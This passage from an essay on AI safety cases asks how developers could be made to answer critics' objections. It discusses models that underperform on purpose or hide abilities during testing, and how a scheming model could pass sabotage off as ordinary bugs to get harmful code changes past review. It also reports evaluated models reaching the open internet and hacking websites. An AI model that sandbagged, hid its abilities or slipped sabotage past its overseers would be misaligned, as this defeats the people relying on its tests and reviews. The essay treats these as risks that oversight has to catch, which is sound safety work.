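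Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, and her colleagues compared assigned critics with sincere ones in two papers published in 2001, using small discussion groups. *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent* found that a devil's advocate, unlike an authentic dissenter, led people to think of more arguments for the view they already held. *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* tested several versions of the devil's advocate role that differed in what the group knew about the advocate's real opinion. Authentic dissent stimulated more and better solutions than any of them.

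The first result raises a concern about requiring safety cases to answer objections. If a company assigns an employee to attack its safety case, the team that wrote the case may find more reasons to think it was right.

In *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (2002), Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey put 201 employees and managers from companies and public bodies into groups of three. In some groups, all three members had initially preferred the same option, and in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used devil's advocacy. Real disagreement was more effective than devil's advocacy at preventing groups from choosing mainly information that supported the option they favoured.

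A follow-up suggests that sincere dissenters can help even when they are wrong. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) gave 135 three-person groups a hiring problem that they could solve only by pooling what each member knew. Groups whose members all initially preferred the same wrong candidate almost never found the right one. Groups that started out divided did better, even if no member preferred the right candidate, and better still if someone did. This supports hearing objections that later turn out to be mistaken.

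There is less evidence from real organisations. Robert Dooley and Gerald Fryxell (1999) surveyed the teams that made strategic decisions at 86 US hospitals and found that the benefits of dissent depended on whether members considered each other loyal and competent. That fits the Israeli department's reliance on respected officers. But a survey can't show that the dissent caused the better decisions.

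### How far the laboratory results carry over

The experiments mostly measured how listeners reacted to dissent, and provide much less evidence about who is better at finding faults. For a safety case, finding the fault is often the hard part. An assigned expert with the company's logs and a few months to study them will probably find more faults than a sincere critic who has only the published version.

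Participants in a laboratory study also risk little by disagreeing for an hour, whereas an employee who disagrees with a product launch may lose a promotion. Being assigned to dissent can therefore give sincere critics at work an excuse to speak. But people who believe an objection may pursue it for months after an assigned critic has moved on to the next job. Nobody really knows which effect is larger in an AI company.

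Who judges the reply also matters. Nemeth's results are most relevant when the people being criticised judge the criticism themselves, because they may become more committed to their original position. An independent judge has no earlier position to defend and can assess an assigned critic's argument on its merits.

### What AI developers could copy

A company or regulator can often get dissent that is both assigned and authentic by appointing someone who already believes the objection, as the US military did with Van Riper. For example, an expert who thinks that models recognise when they are being tested could be appointed to argue that a particular model does so. To avoid another Team B, whoever makes the appointment should state the critic's view openly, and people who have already made up their minds shouldn't choose the whole panel.

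The appointed critic needs to see the evidence behind the safety case, including the test logs and any results the company left out. It may be worth having another team work only from public information, but its failure to find a problem should count for less.

Critics inside the company also need protection. The leader whose training run is under review shouldn't decide whether the colleague who writes OpenAI's dissenting report gets a pay rise. US law provides intelligence analysts with a named person who can investigate pressure on them. A similar role would help critics at the company if the person were independent of the managers involved. Outside critics face a similar problem when the company decides whether to hire them again.

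The Navy's reporting line would be fairly easy to adopt. An AI red team could report to a board committee or a regulator with the power to order changes, and send a copy to the head of the project. If the report goes only to the project's head, the person who most wants to release the model also decides whether anyone else hears about any problems the team found.

The Navy programme, the British handbook and the Israeli department offer no model for a recorded reply to objections, so AI developers would have to add that step themselves. The reply could be short, saying for each objection whether the company had changed the plan and, if not, why not. The company should also record any new limits it put on the red team after the team succeeded. Suppose a company's critics show that its code reviewer misses a certain kind of flaw, and the company excludes that kind from the next round of tests.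 There may be a good reason to exclude it, but a reader who sees only that the reviewer caught all 50 remaining attempts would overestimate how well the reviewer works.

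## Choosing which objections must be answered

A company can probably answer every objection from a six-person red team, but outside critics raise many more. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on Anthropic's August report, *Anthropic Risk Report*, raises dozens in one post. Some are quibbles about definitions, but one is that the company's list of threats is too narrow to support its conclusion. Requiring companies to answer only the "strongest" objections would keep the work manageable, but "strongest" has at least three meanings.

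### What "strongest" could mean

The strongest objection might be the one that most experts share. For the August report, a good candidate is the objection that models may recognise when someone is testing them, which METR, Mowshowitz and Anthropic itself have all raised. An objection that many people reach independently is less likely to be one person's mistake. But experts read one another, so 20 of them may be repeating one argument. A new objection also usually starts with very few supporters.

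"Strongest" could also mean best supported. Anthropic argues that its monitoring would probably reveal a seriously misaligned model. Mowshowitz replies that during one evaluation, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only after events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. That objection is hard to dismiss because it rests on actual events. However, a rule that favours well-documented objections will favour problems that somebody has already found, which the company may have fixed.

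Finally, the strongest objection might be the one that would most damage the safety case if it were true. Anthropic's argument starts from the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. According to Mowshowitz, the company concedes that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false, but he thinks it is probably true for now. A rule that covered only objections critics sincerely hold could therefore miss the objection that this claim is false.

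A material objection, one that would change the decision if it were correct, is strong in this last sense. But the definition leaves open how much support an objection needs and which to answer first if 30 qualify. Governments and scientists have dealt with similar problems for decades.

### Any responsible opposing view

The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 requires federal agencies to write an impact statement before doing anything that would significantly affect the environment. In 1978 the White House's Council on Environmental Quality added a rule that the final statement had to discuss "any responsible opposing view" that the draft had not adequately covered, and give the agency's response.

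The best-known dispute over this rule concerned the northern goshawk, which the US Forest Service had classified as a sensitive species. In 1996 the Service adopted new logging rules for the 11 national forests of Arizona and New Mexico, relying on the view that goshawks are habitat generalists, which can live in many kinds of forest. Other scientists, including some at Arizona's wildlife agency, thought the birds needed old forest with a dense canopy. If they were right, the rules could allow logging in the places that mattered most to the goshawks.

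In *Center for Biological Diversity v. USFS* (2003), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against the Forest Service because its final statement had not disclosed this scientific opposition. A legal digest, ELR's *Center for Biological Diversity v. U.S. Forest Serv* (2003), counts seven studies that the Service failed to discuss and answer. The Service could keep its opinion about goshawks as long as it dealt with the studies openly, and the judges did not decide who was right. The Service's logging rules stayed in force for years.

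"Responsible" is a test of a view's quality rather than its popularity, so a view held by a handful of competent scientists qualifies. That would suit AI, where experts disagree widely and a vote among them would settle little. But the rule doesn't rank the views that qualify, and critics may have to go to court to establish that theirs qualifies. The goshawk ruling came seven years after the Service adopted its plan. Critics can also lose, as in *WildWest Institute v. Bull* (2008), where the Ninth Circuit restated the duty to disclose and respond to opposing views but ruled for the Forest Service in a dispute about a Montana forest.

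The council repealed its regulations in 2025, after President Trump issued an order and an appeals court said the council had no authority to issue binding rules. Agencies now set their own procedures, and some may keep a version of the duty. The Act never mentioned responsible opposing views, but it still requires agencies to publish the comments of government bodies with relevant expertise, and since 2023 it has required them to ensure the scientific integrity of their analysis. In May 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies when reviewing impact statements.

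Arizona's wildlife agency could therefore probably still get its criticism published today, but would find it harder to force a reply. Anyone who wants a lasting duty to answer objections to AI safety cases should put it in the statute, where a change of administration can't remove it so easily.

### Significant comments

Courts worked out a different test for comments on new federal regulations. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires agencies to let the public comment on most proposed rules and to explain the rules they adopt. It doesn't explicitly require agencies to answer the comments, but judges concluded that commenting would be pointless if agencies could ignore them.

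The usual test for which comments an agency must answer comes from a footnote in the D.C. Circuit's ruling in *Home Box Office Inc v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had restricted the films and sports that cable companies and subscription broadcasters could sell, because it feared they would take popular programmes away from free television. The court threw out the restrictions on cable. Under its test, a comment must raise a point that would be relevant if true and would require a change in the rule if the agency accepted it. The comment must also give the facts or policy reasons behind that point, so an agency can ignore pure speculation.

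This is close to the definition of a material objection, plus a modest requirement for support. In the invented safety case, a critic who shows that the test logs predate the final version of the model would get an answer. A critic who claims, without giving a reason, that the model has probably copied itself to a foreign server would not get one, and neither would 40,000 people who sign a letter saying that AI is dangerous, because the number of supporters doesn't count.

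The test is less predictable than it looks. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rejected more than 20 states' plans for controlling ozone pollution that drifts into other states, and imposed a single federal plan on 23 states. It chose the pollution controls partly by their cost-effectiveness across all 23. Courts then blocked the EPA's rejection of 12 states' own plans, which took those states out of the federal plan. The Supreme Court suspended the federal plan by five votes to four in *Ohio v. EPA* (2024). The majority thought the EPA had probably not given a reasoned answer to the concern that the same controls might not make sense for fewer states.

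Justice Amy Coney Barrett disagreed that anyone had properly raised this concern. According to Harvard's environmental and energy law programme (EELP), she argued that the Court itself was the first to frame the objection this way. She also pointed out that the majority had not found the plan unreasonable in substance, and that suspending it would let upwind states keep polluting their neighbours' air for years.

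An AI developer would have the same problem if a judge could decide after a release which objections it should have answered. The developer would probably write a defensive paragraph about every possible objection. A regulator could avoid this by publishing a list of objections in advance and judging the developer only on those. The regulator would need to reopen the list if the facts or the developer's argument changed, as the facts did when 12 states left the EPA's plan.

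### Answering everybody

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, replies to every comment on its drafts, so it doesn't have to choose which objections to answer. Anyone who declares relevant expertise can register as a reviewer. The panel's 2021 report on the physical science of climate change received 78,007 comments from experts and governments, an average of about 333 for each of its 234 authors. At ten minutes per comment, the replies would take 13,000 hours, or more than six years of full-time work for one person.

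The IPCC publishes the comments and replies, so a dissenting scientist can see how the authors dealt with a point. Each chapter also has review editors, who check that the authors have considered the substantive comments. This is an admirable system for reports that take several years, but Anthropic issues risk reports every few months and could not copy it without assigning much of its safety team to answer comments.

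Authors who answer every comment can also give too little attention to the important ones. The IPCC's 2007 report included a statement that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035. During the review, the Japanese government asked how certain this was. The authors replied that they had made appropriate revisions, but the date stayed in the report, and in 2010 the IPCC admitted that the statement was poorly founded.

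Later that year, a review by the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, suggested a sensible compromise. Review editors would identify the most significant issues soon after the comments arrived. Authors would answer those in detail, reply briefly to other substantive comments and not have to respond to corrections of spelling and style. AI companies could handle objections to their safety cases in the same way, but somebody would still have to decide which ones were significant.

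### Ranking objections by their expected effect

One way to decide is to estimate how much each objection would add to the risk. Suppose a company puts the risk of a catastrophe from its new model at 0.1%, and the regulator's limit is 1%. Many experts raise objection A, that monitoring misses more ordinary mistakes than the company assumes. A few raise objection B, that the model deliberately hid its abilities during testing.

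| | Chance it is right | Risk if it is right | Added risk if it is right | Expected added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objection A | 50% | 0.15% | 0.05 points | 0.025 points |
| Objection B | 10% | 3% | 2.9 points | 0.29 points |

The last column is the chance that the objection is right multiplied by the risk it would add. Objection A has more supporters and is five times as likely to be right, but objection B has nearly 12 times the expected effect. Only B could take the risk above the limit. A isn't material, because the company could release the model even at a risk of 0.15%.

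Taking B into account raises the expected risk to 0.39%, which is still below the 1% limit. B would raise it above the limit only if B had more than about a 31% chance of being right. A regulator who looked only at the expected risk might approve the model at once, even though there is a 10% chance that the real risk is three times the limit. A good answer from the company could show whether it is.

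But these results depend on probabilities that somebody has to make up. If the company puts B's chance of being right at 0.5%, B's expected effect falls to 0.0145 points and it drops below A. If B's supporters choose 40%, the expected risk rises to 1.26%, and the company shouldn't release the model. Nobody has the data to show that either figure is unreasonable, so whoever sets the probabilities largely controls the ranking.

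People can also manipulate the ranking without changing the total. If the company divides B into 20 narrower objections, each about a different way the model might have hidden its abilities, each gets a probability of 0.5% and ranks below A. The company can then answer A and leave all 20 for later.

The calculation is more useful for finding disagreements than for settling them. A regulator could ask the company, the critics and a few independent experts for estimates, and require an answer to any objection that is important under at least one defensible set of estimates. If the company estimates 0.5% and a competent critic estimates 40%, the regulator has good reason to make the company explain its figure.

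### Who should choose

The developer knows the system best and can think of objections that outsiders would miss. But it has a reason to choose A, because it can answer A with a small adjustment to its estimates. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that appoints part of the company's board, can demand an external review of a risk report. As of August it had not done so, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Mowshowitz thinks the Trust should at least ask for one next time.

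A regulator has no model to sell, and it can compare several companies' safety cases and notice when one company avoids a question that the others answer. But regulators have interests of their own. The FDA, for instance, approved aducanumab based on an argument it had never asked its advisers about. A government that wants its country to win an AI race, or wants to slow AI down, may choose questions that serve that goal.

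An independent panel could avoid both problems, provided that people with a settled view don't pick all its members, as they did for Team B's study of Soviet aims. Less obviously, even a balanced panel can reject the minority objections it needs to find if it decides by majority vote. If only two of its nine members take an objection seriously, the objection loses by seven votes to two.

Critics could also choose the objections themselves, as they do in nuclear licensing, subject to a board's approval. If every critic could submit only two, most would drop their weaker ones. Critics also know what they meant, whereas a panel may turn a sharp objection into a bland one. But a well-funded group could recruit 50 critics and submit 100 objections, while a researcher working alone could submit only two.

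A mixed system would probably work better than any of these. Four of the nine US Supreme Court justices can agree to take up a case, though it takes a majority to decide one. A panel of nine AI experts could similarly choose six objections by majority vote and reserve three more places for objections that at least two members support. Objection B would then get an answer. The critics who raised an objection could approve its wording, and the regulator could remove an objection that had no factual basis, provided it gave its reasons in writing.

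Some of the reserved places would go to bad objections. That is tolerable, because answering a bad objection might take the company a few days, while missing B could mean releasing a model with 30 times the risk the company had claimed. The panel would still need a way to find objections that none of its members had thought of.

### Finding out where experts disagree

Experts who disagree about AI often argue past each other, so the objections they raise most often may not be the ones that divide them. One way to find the ones that do is an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to identify evidence that would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023, after subject experts and generalist forecasters had disagreed widely about AI risk in an earlier tournament.

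The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes a study of 22 participants who disagreed about that risk. The "concerned" group, made up of experts, typically put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The "sceptical" group, mostly forecasters with excellent records on other subjects, typically put it at 0.12%. Together, the participants looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030, then estimated how much each possible answer would change their view of the risk.

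This method resembles the ranking of objections A and B, except that both sides supply the numbers. It can therefore identify questions that matter to only one side, or questions where the two sides would react to the same evidence in opposite ways. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would conclude before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

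*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) describes its project as exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration. The participants hardly changed their minds, and even one of the best questions they found was likely to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or roughly one percentage point out of 20. If they couldn't find a question that would close more of the gap in two months of structured discussion, a panel shouldn't expect companies and their critics to agree about the overall danger of AI.

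However, the discussions helped locate the disagreement. When the researchers asked about the next thousand years and a broader set of very bad outcomes, such as a large fall in population or in people's well-being, the typical estimates were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon a disaster might come and what kind it would be, rather than whether AI could ever do serious harm.

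The method may work better for a safety case than it did for forecasts about the rest of the century, because the questions are narrower. A critic and a company might never agree on the chance of human extinction, but they could agree on a test of whether a particular model failed on purpose. For example, researchers might be able to suppress the model's ability to recognise tests and then repeat the 50 attempts. If both sides say beforehand that the result would change their estimates substantially, the objection that the model failed on purpose deserves one of the places on the list. The Forecasting Research Institute's study is encouraging at most, because it had only 22 participants and its forecasts date from early 2023.

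### Objections written by AI

AI models can now write objections too. For its August 2026 report, Anthropic had its model Claude review the section on misalignment, and devoted about two pages to the result. The Next Web reports that the company gave an instance of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, left out or unnecessarily redacted anything the company knew. The review took 24 minutes.

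Claude first noted that it was a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models. It called the section candid and largely faithful, but judged one part "more reassuring than the full record supports". A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data, which could make their results less trustworthy. Claude also objected that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the incidents most informative about the model's alignment, when it could have published a version without the sensitive details.

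These are good objections. A critic with only the public report could hardly have made the last one, and a human reviewer would have needed much longer than 24 minutes to search the company's records. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said some would have been worth addressing in greater detail with more time, but it published the report anyway.

Jurkovic and colleagues wrote a much harsher review, but they were judging the argument itself, whereas Claude was checking the draft against the company's records. It might be best to have an AI search the records for omissions and independent people decide what those omissions mean.

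Claude's conflict of interest is more serious than an ordinary employee's because Mythos 5 is one of the models the report covers. If it were hiding dangerous goals, which the section tries to rule out, it would have good reason to make minor criticisms and leave out the fatal one. Its review can add objections to the list, but its failure to find one is very weak evidence that none exists. A model from another developer would have a smaller stake in the result, though Anthropic might not want to let a rival's model read its internal messages.

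Objections that are easy to produce can also be too numerous to answer. A critic with an AI model could produce 1,000 objections to a risk report in an afternoon, each citing a real page and sounding reasonable. If each one took the company two hours to answer, answering them all would take one employee about a year. The company could use AI to write the replies, but then the whole exchange might take place without anyone reading it.

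In 2017 the FCC received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake, including 7.7 million from one college student. Many of the fake comments were easy to spot because they used the same few phrases. A modern language model could write each one differently, so counting supporters is now an even worse way to find the strongest objection.

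AI can also help sort the objections by grouping duplicates and matching each one to the claim it disputes. But the developer shouldn't treat its own model's sorting as final, because merging two objections can remove the detail that made one of them a serious challenge to the safety case. The critics should be able to see the groups and ask for corrections.

A simple safeguard is to require a named expert to adopt each objection, whether a person or an AI wrote it, and to limit how many each expert can adopt. The expert would also have to say what evidence would settle it. This would keep the number of objections manageable while preserving the benefits of AI, since a researcher with no staff could still use it to check a long report and then adopt the two best objections. It would exclude AI-generated objections that no expert took seriously, but the panel could keep one of its reserved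 places for those.

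## Telling a real answer from a formal one

A panel can choose its objections well and still get replies that make the model no safer. The safety case for the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft, was full of reassurances that made the aircraft no safer. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably overflowed during in-flight refuelling and reached a pipe carrying very hot air. The engineers who wrote the safety case had considered a fire in that part of the aircraft and explained why the risk was under control.

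### The Nimrod's safety case

The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate, and he published *The Nimrod Review* (2009) three years after the fire. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had written most of the safety case, a project team at the Ministry of Defence had finished it, and the defence technology company QinetiQ had served as independent adviser. The safety case took four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds.

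According to the review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE left 40% of the hazards "open", meaning not fully dealt with, and about 30% "unclassified". Haddon-Cave found that BAE deliberately kept the number of open hazards from its customer at the handover meetings in 2004. The project team and QinetiQ signed the work off anyway, QinetiQ without having read any of BAE's reports. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalls that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. BAE had left the hazard that probably destroyed XV230 both open and unclassified, and the ministry's team later rated it "tolerable".

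Where the safety case did give reasons, many were wrong. *MASSC Issue 3*, the British military's manual on aircraft safety cases, lists the errors. According to the safety case, a fire detection and suppression system protected the area, but the area had no such system. The safety case also described the hot pipe as in use only while the engines started, but crews used it throughout the flight. It gave the expected leak rate for a fuel coupling as once in a million flying hours, but the fleet had about 30 such leaks in 1988, and by 2006 it had one a fortnight.

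Suppose a dissenting engineer had asked in 2005 what would happen if fuel leaked near the pipe. The reply could have been that the pipe was cold in flight, that leaks were extremely rare and that a suppression system would put out any fire. This answer would have been specific and relevant, but all three parts would have been false. A judge who was good at following arguments would probably have accepted it, though a mechanic at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' base, could probably have refuted it in a few minutes. But hardly anyone at Kinloss knew the safety case existed, and the only computer with full access to it was in a BAE office.

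Haddon-Cave blamed a general assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. He still thought safety cases were worth keeping, but he wanted the armed forces to write their own, keep them short and easy to understand, and give a major role to the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also called for an independent regulator. Defence Equipment & Support, the ministry's procurement organisation, counts the creation of that regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, among the review's most significant results. In a December 2009 statement, *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), he welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations.

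BAE's public response is an example of a reply that may be true but doesn't answer the criticism. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* quotes the company's statement that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined". That uncertainty doesn't explain why BAE left 40% of the hazards open. The company may have said more elsewhere.

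### What paper answers look like

The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022) lists faults that British nuclear inspectors keep finding. Some authors argue uncertainties away, or move a problem into "a forward action plan with uncertain timescales". An AI company would do the second if it answered an objection about deliberate failure by promising to develop more realistic tests without saying when.

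A harder fault to spot is when the author of a safety case assumes something early on and later treats it as fact, though nobody has checked it. The assumption might be that two safety systems are far enough apart that one fire wouldn't destroy both. A company could similarly assume on page 10 that its model doesn't recognise tests, then cite page 10 when a critic raises the question.

The inspectors are also suspicious when expert judgement always favours the safety case. If a company's experts settle ten doubts by judgement and decide that none needs further work or spending, they may have chosen their conclusion in advance.

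An answer's length doesn't help much in judging whether it is real. Haddon-Cave complained of reports with a "thud factor", padded partly to justify the invoice. "You are right, and we have removed the permission" is nine words long and would be an excellent answer. Auditors can also miss a merely formal answer, because they tend to check the process rather than the substance. Such an auditor would record that an AI company had answered all nine objections within 30 days, without judging the answers.

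### Methods for recording doubts

Engineers have developed several ways to make an unanswered doubt visible. Many of them draw safety cases as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation, with rectangles for claims and circles for evidence. The 2021 version of the standard lets a critic challenge a particular part of the diagram and mark that part as defeated if the challenge succeeds. Readers can then see which claim is in dispute. But Haddon-Cave has seen diagrams that were yards long, and warns of "false comfort in complexity". The notation also provides no way to judge whether a reply is good.

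Under the method that Goodenough and colleagues proposed in 2013, now usually called eliminative argumentation, people are entitled to confidence in a claim only to the extent that somebody has removed the reasons for doubting it. In one of their examples, a developer claims that the key markings on a medical device are unambiguous, and its evidence is a log in which no user made a mistake. But there may have been too few trials to reveal an ambiguity, or the users or their working conditions may have been unusual. On this view, a successful test supports a claim only if the developer can name the doubt that it removes.

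This method lets a judge ask which doubts the evidence in a reply removes. If a company runs its 50 tests again with a different code reviewer, it removes the doubt about whether the first reviewer was exceptionally careful, but not the doubt about whether the model failed on purpose. BlackBerry QNX's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* describes using the method in industry. The company, which makes software for cars and other machines, says the method puts confirmation bias to good use by asking engineers to argue that their system is unsafe, though this is a vendor's account of its own work.

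Assurance 2.0, which Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed, tracks doubts more strictly. Bloomfield and colleagues explain that its software lets anyone attach a doubt, even one as vague as "I think there's something missing here", to any part of the argument. The software then treats that part as unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it, up to the top claim. The safety case stays incomplete until somebody investigates the doubt.

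The developer then fixes the problem, refutes the doubt, or accepts it as a residual risk. Accepting it requires a justification, and the risk must be small enough. The software keeps refuted doubts so that the next person with the same worry can find the exchange.

The developer can refute a doubt by raising a second doubt about it, but Bloomfield and colleagues warn that simply contradicting the critic achieves nothing. If the critic writes that the model failed its tests on purpose and the developer writes that it did not, the doubt remains. A useful reply challenges a step in the critic's reasoning. For instance, the model could only have failed on purpose if it could tell the tests from ordinary work, and the developer might be able to show that it couldn't.

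A company could still produce a clean diagram without doing much. The software counts every step as sound until someone objects, so a safety case that no critic has read looks perfect. It also stops counting a residual risk as a problem once the developer has accepted it, so people have to judge whether the developer's justification was good.

### Why counting answered doubts is misleading

Goodenough and colleagues judge a safety case much less by how many doubts the developer has removed than by which ones are left. In the keypad example, the developer had removed four out of six. Goodenough and colleagues write this as 4|6 and insist that it isn't a fraction, so nobody should conclude that the keypad is 67% safe.

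BAE had closed about 60% of the Nimrod's hazards, but the fatal one was among the 40% still open. Closing a hazard doesn't prove much, since the ministry's team closed the fatal one by giving it the wrong rating.

A score is also easy to manipulate. A developer that has removed four doubts out of six can add 14 trivial ones, remove them all and report 18 out of 20. A more conscientious developer might search harder and find two serious doubts that it can't yet remove, which would lower its score to four out of eight. A regulator that rewarded high scores would therefore discourage developers from looking for problems.

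### How the DeepMind reviewers worked

A company can't answer doubts about its safety case until someone finds them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes in unusual detail how six people looked for them. Each reviewer read the safety case alone and wrote down concerns before discussing them with the others, so that the group wouldn't settle on one person's view. Many of the problems in the final review were on these first lists. Reviewers with more experience of AI and safety engineering found more of these problems.

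Two reviewers then checked the logic of every step. Each took one branch of the argument, and they criticised each other's work. They listed the defeaters they found and marked them on DeepMind's diagram. Other reviewers worked out how a model could cause severe harm in practice. In one scenario, staff come to rely on AI so heavily that the company's safety checks decay, and a later model takes advantage of this.

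A step-by-step list can miss weaknesses that matter only in combination, and the three counter-cases helped to catch these. The first concerns DeepMind's tests. The reviewers could not rule out that the model had underperformed on purpose, they thought the tests were narrow and less independent than their number suggested, and they didn't know which tools the model would have in use. DeepMind might have a passable reply to each point and still have no good reason to rely on the tests. A duty to answer should therefore let critics submit a combined objection and require the company to answer it as a whole.

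Two of the reviewers also tried to weigh the evidence mathematically, as in the calculation about the 50 caught attempts. They found that this forced them to think carefully, but the results weren't directly useful. The review gives no numbers because the probabilities were too subjective. Anyone judging AI companies' replies will probably also have to use words such as "weak" and "moderate", as the review did.

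After about four person-months of work, the reviewers went back to their first lists and found several important points that they had never developed. One was that a model may have part of an ability, whereas the safety case treats abilities as present or absent. The review was also a single round, and the reviewers and DeepMind did not exchange arguments.

### One objection and its possible answers

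The CrowdStrike objection is an example of what the next rounds might look like. The CrowdStrike update did enormous damage without anyone hiding anything, which is a reason to doubt DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. If that premise is true, a model under similar oversight could cause severe harm only if it was as good at hiding its actions as the very best humans.

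The replies below are invented. An empty one would be "CrowdStrike is a different company, and our release process has multiple robust safeguards." It doesn't name a safeguard, give any evidence, or make the premise less doubtful.

DeepMind's most natural reply is that CrowdStrike's update was an accident, and the safety case is about scheming. This argument is stronger than it may seem, because software companies release so many changes that a few disastrous ones will get through by chance, and a saboteur can't count on that. If the checks stop 999 out of 1,000 harmful changes, a model that submits one will almost certainly fail. To succeed, it would have to know which flaw the checks will miss, or keep trying without raising suspicion. Either might take roughly the kind of stealth that DeepMind tested for.

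But the reply doesn't fit DeepMind's top claim, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", which doesn't mention scheming. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had chosen this broad wording on purpose, because it expected oversight to prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. If so, an accident that got past ordinary oversight is relevant.

The reply also depends on a failed attempt looking like sabotage. Engineers submit faulty code every day, and their colleagues send it back without suspecting them of malice. A model could try several harmful changes and pass off the rejected ones as ordinary bugs. It would only need to avoid suspicion until the damage was done, and faulty software at Knight Capital did its damage in 45 minutes.

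The dispute now depends on how many harmful changes get past the checks and how many a model could submit before somebody became suspicious, both of which the company could measure. The company could plant 300 harmless imitations of dangerous flaws in ordinary-looking updates, without trying especially hard to hide them. If the checks caught all 300, the company could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such flaws get through. That would be new evidence, but it might not be enough. If 1% got through and a model could make ten attempts before anyone became suspicious, it would have nearly a 10% chance of success. The company could strengthen its answer by releasing every update to a small group of machines first, as CrowdStrike started doing for this type of update after the outage.

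DeepMind could also narrow its claim to severe harm through scheming. The objection would then lose much of its force, because accidents would be outside the safety case. But the narrower safety case would no longer justify using the model where its mistakes could be disastrous. That use would need a separate safety case about accidents. Alternatively, the company could stop the model from changing live services and claim only that it is safe under that restriction. Narrowing the claim is a real answer only if the company narrows its use of the model to match, because otherwise the risk stays the same.

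Finally, the company could accept the doubt. It might estimate the chance of severe harm by this route at 1 in 10,000 over the next four months, roughly the period for which DeepMind expected its safety case to hold. It would explain that the model's access to live services helps it fix security holes, and that losing this help would be more dangerous than accepting the risk. It would name the executive who accepted the risk, and promise to reconsider if a single planted flaw got through. A critic might consider 1 in 10,000 absurdly low, but would have a specific estimate to dispute.

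A judge should also watch for a developer that dismisses a counter-example by raising the threshold for severe harm. DeepMind has elsewhere described severe harm as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society, so it could say that the CrowdStrike outage wasn't severe. The reviewers had to choose their own threshold of $1 billion, and DeepMind may have good reasons to prefer a higher one. But a developer shouldn't be able to set the threshold after it has seen the counter-example.

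### A response record

A regulator could require companies to keep a public record of each exchange in a standard form. This is how the CrowdStrike objection might look, again with invented answers:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Objection, in its author's words | "One faulty update can cause severe harm without anyone hiding anything." |
| Part of the safety case affected | The premise about humans under ordinary oversight, and the claim about stealth that depends on it |
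| Answer | Claim narrowed: the model can no longer change live services itself |
| Evidence | The new access settings, and a test in which the model tried to make 40 changes and failed each time |
| Author's rejoinder | "It can still write a faulty change that a hurried engineer approves." |
| Independent ruling | Partly answered. The company must measure how often engineers approve faulty changes written by the model |
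| Date for review | In four months, or earlier if the model gets new permissions |

Quoting the critic's own words matters because a company that paraphrases the objection may turn it into "concerns about software reliability", which is much easier to answer. Naming the part of the safety case that the objection affects shows what else is in doubt if the critic is right, and prevents the company from replying at length about some other part.

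In the example, the company's answer is honest and its evidence is sound, and a judge in a hurry might have accepted both. The critic's rejoinder pointed out a gap in the answer, which is that the model could still cause the same harm through a human. One rejoinder is probably enough in most cases, because some critics will never be satisfied and the judge has to rule eventually.

The Nimrod case suggests two additions. Everyone who signs the record should list the documents they have read, which would have shown that QinetiQ hadn't read the reports it was endorsing. Someone who works with the system every day should also check the factual statements. At an AI company, this could be an engineer who uses the model and knows what permissions it has in practice. The engineer shouldn't report to the person who wrote the reply.

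The review date keeps the record from being left neglected on a shelf, as Haddon-Cave found other documents had been. Review matters because an answer about a model's abilities can become wrong within months.

### Evidence that outsiders can't see

If a company shows sensitive evidence only to trusted reviewers, as the DeepMind reviewers recommend, the public record could show who has examined it and whether the ruling depends on it. For an objection about a pathogen filter, for example, the public entry could show that testers tried 2,000 times to get past the filter and that the judge has seen which attempts succeeded, without describing any of them.

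If the critic isn't allowed to see the evidence either, they could nominate someone with the necessary clearance who shares their doubts. This person would read the evidence, write a confidential reply and tell the critic only whether the answer seems adequate. This isn't ideal, but the critic has more reason to trust their own nominee than a reviewer the company chose.

If a company won't show its evidence to anyone independent, the judge should decide as if the evidence didn't exist. Otherwise the company's strongest reply to every objection would be to cite a secret document.

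### Making evasion expensive

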